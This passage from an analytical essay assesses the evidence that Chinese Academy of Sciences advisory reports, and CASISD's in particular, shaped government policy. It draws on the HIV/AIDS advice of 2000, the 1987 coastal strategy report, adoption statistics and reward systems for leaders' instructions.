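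A national AI research programme funded the article, and there is no sign that the office drafting the five-year plan commissioned it. The article appeared on 13 February 2026. China adopted the previous five-year plan in March of that plan's first year, so if the new plan followed the same timetable, the article came out too late to affect the plan's text. But Pan and Liu submitted their first version on 9 July 2025, when officials could still have used its ideas.

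## What is known of the reports' influence

Ten years before CASISD opened, two CAS officials, Wang Shu and Liu Fengsong (2006), compared the academy's advice on HIV/AIDS with later government policy in *以艾滋病防治咨询研究为例 分析中科院学部咨询研究的科学思想库功能*. They considered the reports they examined, from the Academic Division for life sciences and medicine, one of the best examples of the Divisions working as a scientific think tank.

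### The HIV/AIDS studies

The epidemiologist Zeng Yi, a CAS member, led the studies. In February 2000 the Division sent the State Council an appeal to stop the spread of AIDS. Zeng's team found that HIV had reached 31 provinces and regions and was spreading fast, although a large-scale epidemic had not yet begun. They warned of a national disaster if prevention remained weak. A second report, in March 2004, warned that HIV was moving from high-risk groups into the general population. The Division planned a third, on vaccine research, for 2006.

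The team visited remote and high-risk areas, spoke face to face with people in high-risk groups, and studied what had worked in other countries. Their advice was controversial because some people feared that describing the epidemic frankly would damage China's image, and others said that handing out condoms and clean needles meant tolerating vice. Some of the proposals also conflicted with existing regulations.

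Wang and Liu summarised the reports, listed later government measures by theme, and judged how well the two matched. They did not score the recommendations individually. The table shows the six recommendations of 2000 alongside the measures they listed.

| Recommendation in 2000 | Later measures |
|---|---|
| A national leading group under the premier or a vice-premier | State Council committee on AIDS under Vice-Premier Wu Yi (February 2004) |
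| Broad and lasting public education | Guidance from the health ministry (2002, 2004) and the Party's Publicity Department (2004) |
| Stronger legal control of the blood supply | 1.25 billion yuan for blood stations in central and western China (2001–2005); new rules for blood stations (2005) |
| Changes to laws on prostitution and drugs, with interim protection for work on condoms, clean needles and methadone | Trials of methadone, a substitute for heroin (2003); promotion of condoms (2004); no change to the laws listed |
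| Research on behaviour, epidemiology, drugs and vaccines | None listed |
| More money and staff | Central funding up from 15 million to 100 million yuan a year (from 2001); local teams for high-risk groups (2004) |

The second report recommended more education in the countryside and wider use of methods that had succeeded in trials. The government's plan for 2006–2010 included both. For example, it set a target of providing methadone to more than 70% of eligible opiate users in counties with at least 500 registered drug users. The report also recommended expert advisory groups in Beijing and the provinces, but these are not among the plan's measures.

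Wang and Liu concluded that the government's main ideas matched the advice and that many details were identical. They conceded that, for institutional reasons, they could not tell from this how far decision-makers had used the reports. They still claimed that the match at least proved an important influence. This does not follow, because officials could have reached the same policies from the same foreign experience, other advisers or the growing number of infections. Wang and Liu did not examine these possibilities in their comparison.

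The dates also make the reports' influence harder to establish. Wu Yi's committee began work a month before the second report, which recommended stronger leadership. That report's final recommendation was to carry out the government's own five-year plan, so on this point the policy came before the advice.

Both authors worked in the CAS bureau that served the academy's members, and Wang ran the bureau's office for the Division whose reports they were judging. They had good access to the reports but also an interest in finding them influential. They chose a case they already regarded as a success and did not compare it with advice that the government had ignored.

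The match on methadone is the most persuasive part of the comparison. Almost any adviser would have recommended more public education, but methadone was contentious in 2000, and the government began trials three years later. Some influence is therefore plausible, but the match doesn't establish that the report caused the trials.

Wang and Liu wanted the Divisions to start tracking what happened to reports after submission. They also complained that members had too few research staff to support them, so a report's quality often depended on how much time and energy one member could spare. CASISD later took on that supporting role.

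### What it takes to trace a report

The influence of an internal report from 1987 is much easier to trace. In it, Wang Jian, a researcher at an institute under the state planning commission, proposed that China's coastal regions join the international economy by importing materials on a large scale and exporting processed goods. The Xinhua news agency submitted the report to the leadership. The political scientist Wang Shaoguang describes what followed in *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, an extract from his 2014 book.

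The report attracted intense attention from top leaders. In January 1988 Deng Xiaoping called for bolder and faster opening of the coast. The Politburo approved a coastal development strategy on 6 February, and the State Council held a conference on the strategy on 4 March. Two weeks later the State Council enlarged the coastal open zones to cover 140 cities and counties and 160 million people.

This account gives the author, the title, the route to the leadership and the formal decisions, and each event followed the last within months. The conference also used the slogan "large-scale imports and large-scale exports", which Wang Shaoguang also uses to describe Wang Jian's proposal. If the phrase comes from the original report, its use at the conference is good evidence that officials borrowed from the report.

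However, the account does not quote an instruction from Deng on the report itself or explain what the leaders were planning before they read it. The State Council was also extending existing zones, so Wang Jian did not originate the policy of opening the coast. His report more probably affected how far and how fast the leaders opened it. A historian would need earlier drafts of the policy and records of the leaders' discussions to determine the report's influence.

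A comparable case is the 1986 letter from four CAS members about strategic technologies. Wang Shaoguang quotes Deng's written instruction on it: "This is a matter of swift decision-making without any delays." More than 200 experts then spent six months designing the "863" programme, which the leaders approved after three rounds of review. The letter clearly put the subject on the agenda, but the four members had less control over the programme's contents, which many other people helped to write.

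Another of the six cases is a 1993 report on state capacity by Wang Shaoguang and the economist Hu Angang. Wang says that six of its seven recommendations became official policy. As with the HIV/AIDS comparison, someone with a stake in the report compared its advice with policy and counted the matches.

### CASISD's ranking and anniversary

The public evidence about CASISD's influence is much less detailed than the evidence about the 1987 case. CASISD says that at the end of 2019 it ranked first, on behalf of CAS, in a comprehensive assessment of the institutions in the national high-end think tank programme. It also says that the programme's council, decision-makers, other institutions and the general public have recognised its growing influence.

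At a government press conference in September 2020, Xie Pengyun, head of the CAS planning bureau, gave a narrower version of the result, saying that CAS had come first among nine comprehensive think tanks (Lu Chengkuan, 2020, *中科院连续8年居自然指数全球首位,“率先行动”计划第一阶段硕果累累*). The programme had more than twenty members at the time, so CAS led its own category, and CASISD's wording makes the result sound broader than it was. The category began with ten institutions, and the merger of two founding members in 2018 probably explains the drop to nine.

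The council that oversees the programme, rather than CAS itself, ranked CAS first. Neither CASISD nor Xie gives the criteria or the scores. A comprehensive assessment could count research, management, publications and international contacts as well as advice that leaders used. The ranking is therefore good evidence that the council valued CAS's work, but it does not show how many reports affected a decision.

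Xie's most concrete example was a third-party evaluation of China's campaign against poverty, which CAS carried out every year from 2016 to 2020. Researchers surveyed more than 530 counties and 4,000 villages in 22 provinces, and studied three counties in full. This major national task suggests that the government trusted the academy to check the work of officials. But the researchers were evaluating a policy that leaders had already chosen, and Xie credited CAS as a whole without explaining what CASISD contributed.

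At a conference in Beijing marking CASISD's tenth anniversary in November 2026, Pan Jiaofeng said that the institute had played an important role in the country's major policy decisions, according to Zhang Nan (2026) in *第七届智库科学与工程国际研讨会举行*. Zhang's article, which appeared in the academy's own newspaper, does not mention any particular decision or report. Such a claim is to be expected in an anniversary speech and is weak evidence of influence.

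None of these accounts gives the number of CASISD reports that officials adopted, or the number that received a written instruction. The nearest figure from CAS is Wang Yangzong's count of nearly 400 reports and proposals that the Academic Divisions produced in about ten years, whether or not anyone used them.

More useful figures probably exist. Zhao found that the Central Committee General Office regularly sends its contributors acceptance certificates and statistics. If CASISD's reports go there, the institute or the academy presumably has a record of how many the office accepted.

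Other institutions have released figures without revealing their advice. Zhejiang University's think tank newsletter, *浙江大学智库建设工作简报* (2019), reported that the university's centre for regional development had taken on 26 priority topics that year from the programme's council and central decision-making departments. The centre was still trying to join the programme at the time. The figure measures demand for the centre's research, not its effect, but CASISD has given no equivalent figure in its history or at its anniversary.

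### Adoption, instructions and policy

The best available statistics on adoption are for reports from universities. Zhao and Xiao, writing in Melbourne Asia Review, found that Chinese universities submitted 8,878 advisory reports in 2012 and officials adopted 4,407. In 2021, universities submitted 44,874 and officials adopted 21,967. The average adoption rate over the decade was 47.6%.

The universities count their own output and report it each year to a national information network for the humanities and social sciences. Zhao explains that a report counts as adopted if the university has evidence that a government agency accepted it. The agency may be a city office or a central one, so the total combines reports on local matters with reports that reached Beijing.

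These figures describe the system around CASISD, not the institute's own record. Its adoption rate could be higher because specialists write its reports and CAS has high standing, or lower because the central leadership is more selective than a city office.

Adoption means only that an office has accepted a report, perhaps to edit it for an internal journal. A written instruction means that a leader has responded to it. Crediting a report with a policy change requires showing that the government would not have made the change without it. Many reports never get past adoption, and some instructions have very little effect.

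Zhao describes a points system in the city of Yinchuan that scores adoption and instructions separately. A department earns 5 points if the city's information office accepts an item and 25 if the Central Committee General Office does. An instruction from a top central leader earns 30 points, and one from a regional leader earns 20. As Zhao describes it, the system awards no points for a change in policy. Departments therefore have much more reason to count acceptances and instructions than to find out what happened afterwards.

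Researchers can confuse these outcomes too. The adoption rate fell from 53.49% in 2013 to 42.9% in 2018, which Zhao and Xiao took as a sign that instructions had become harder to obtain. One interviewee told them that leaders were growing more cautious about giving instructions, but the adoption rate cannot confirm this because it mostly reflects choices by the offices that receive reports. They wrote in Melbourne Asia Review that the rate had not returned to its ten-year average by 2021, although their own totals for that year give about 49%.

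### Reasons for belief and doubt

There are good reasons to expect CASISD's reports to have some influence. The institute probably has a direct route to the General Office, and its staff know subjects that few officials have time to master. If a leader writes a specific instruction, the bodies concerned have to respond. Zhao gives the example of Xi's 2011 instruction on poverty in southern Jiangxi, after which 31 ministries sent teams to investigate and the region received central funding.

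Far less eminent advisers have sometimes reached China's top leaders. In 2018 a private think tank in Shenzhen sent a report through the city's Party office, and Xi wrote an instruction on it. According to Zhao, this helped lay the basis for the national plan for the Greater Bay Area, which links Hong Kong and Macau with cities in Guangdong. Shenzhen's Party secretary, who had an interest in stressing Xi's support, said the instruction had set the city's direction. Zhao calls the case uncommon, but if a private think tank can have such influence, an institute of the national academy should be able to as well.

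Secrecy makes claims of influence almost impossible to check, because an institution can publicise its successes while its failures remain confidential. Gan reports that CAS, in its latest list of notable advice, takes credit for promoting a resource-saving society and a system of zones for different kinds of land use. Gan does not explain how the academy's advice led to either.

Rewards give authors a further reason to seek a leader's attention. Zhao found that some research institutions pay up to 100,000 yuan for a report that wins an instruction from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body. That is about what the average academic earned in 2018 (90,000 to 120,000 yuan). A report accepted by the general office of the Central Committee or the State Council earns 13,000 to 30,000 yuan. Universities may also treat an instruction from a Standing Committee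 member as roughly equal to a paper in a leading social science journal.

There is no public evidence that CASISD pays such rewards, although the national programme lets its members spend their grants on bonuses. Some CASISD staff support the principle. Wen, Wu and Yang recommended that science journals tie their employees' appraisals to the number and quality of advisory outputs officials adopt. They were writing about editors, but the same incentive would encourage a think tank's researchers to write reports that officials are likely to accept.

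The reports' influence is still harder to judge because the General Office prefers subjects that leaders already favour, so advice and policy will often match even when the advice had no effect. For example, the carbon neutrality study began after China had announced its target, so it could have influenced how the country pursued the target but not the decision to set it.

CASISD also has many competitors. Universities alone submitted nearly 45,000 reports in 2021, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the national advisory commission both advised on science planning. When several bodies recommend similar policies, each can correctly say that its advice matched the final policy. Scientific advice as a whole may therefore have more influence than outsiders can attribute to any one institution.

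Competition does not guarantee independent advice either. Zhao concluded that more and more academics were adjusting their work to suit the Party leadership. In Zhao's view, an author whose report displeases a leader faces little political danger beyond never receiving an instruction from that leader. That penalty is serious for scholars whose pay and promotion depend on instructions, but mild for those with other ways to advance. Zeng's team took a greater risk in 2000, when it asked the State Council to protect work that conflicted with existing rules. Zeng and the other CAS members involved already held the country's highest honorary title in science, so they had less to lose than a junior researcher at CASISD.
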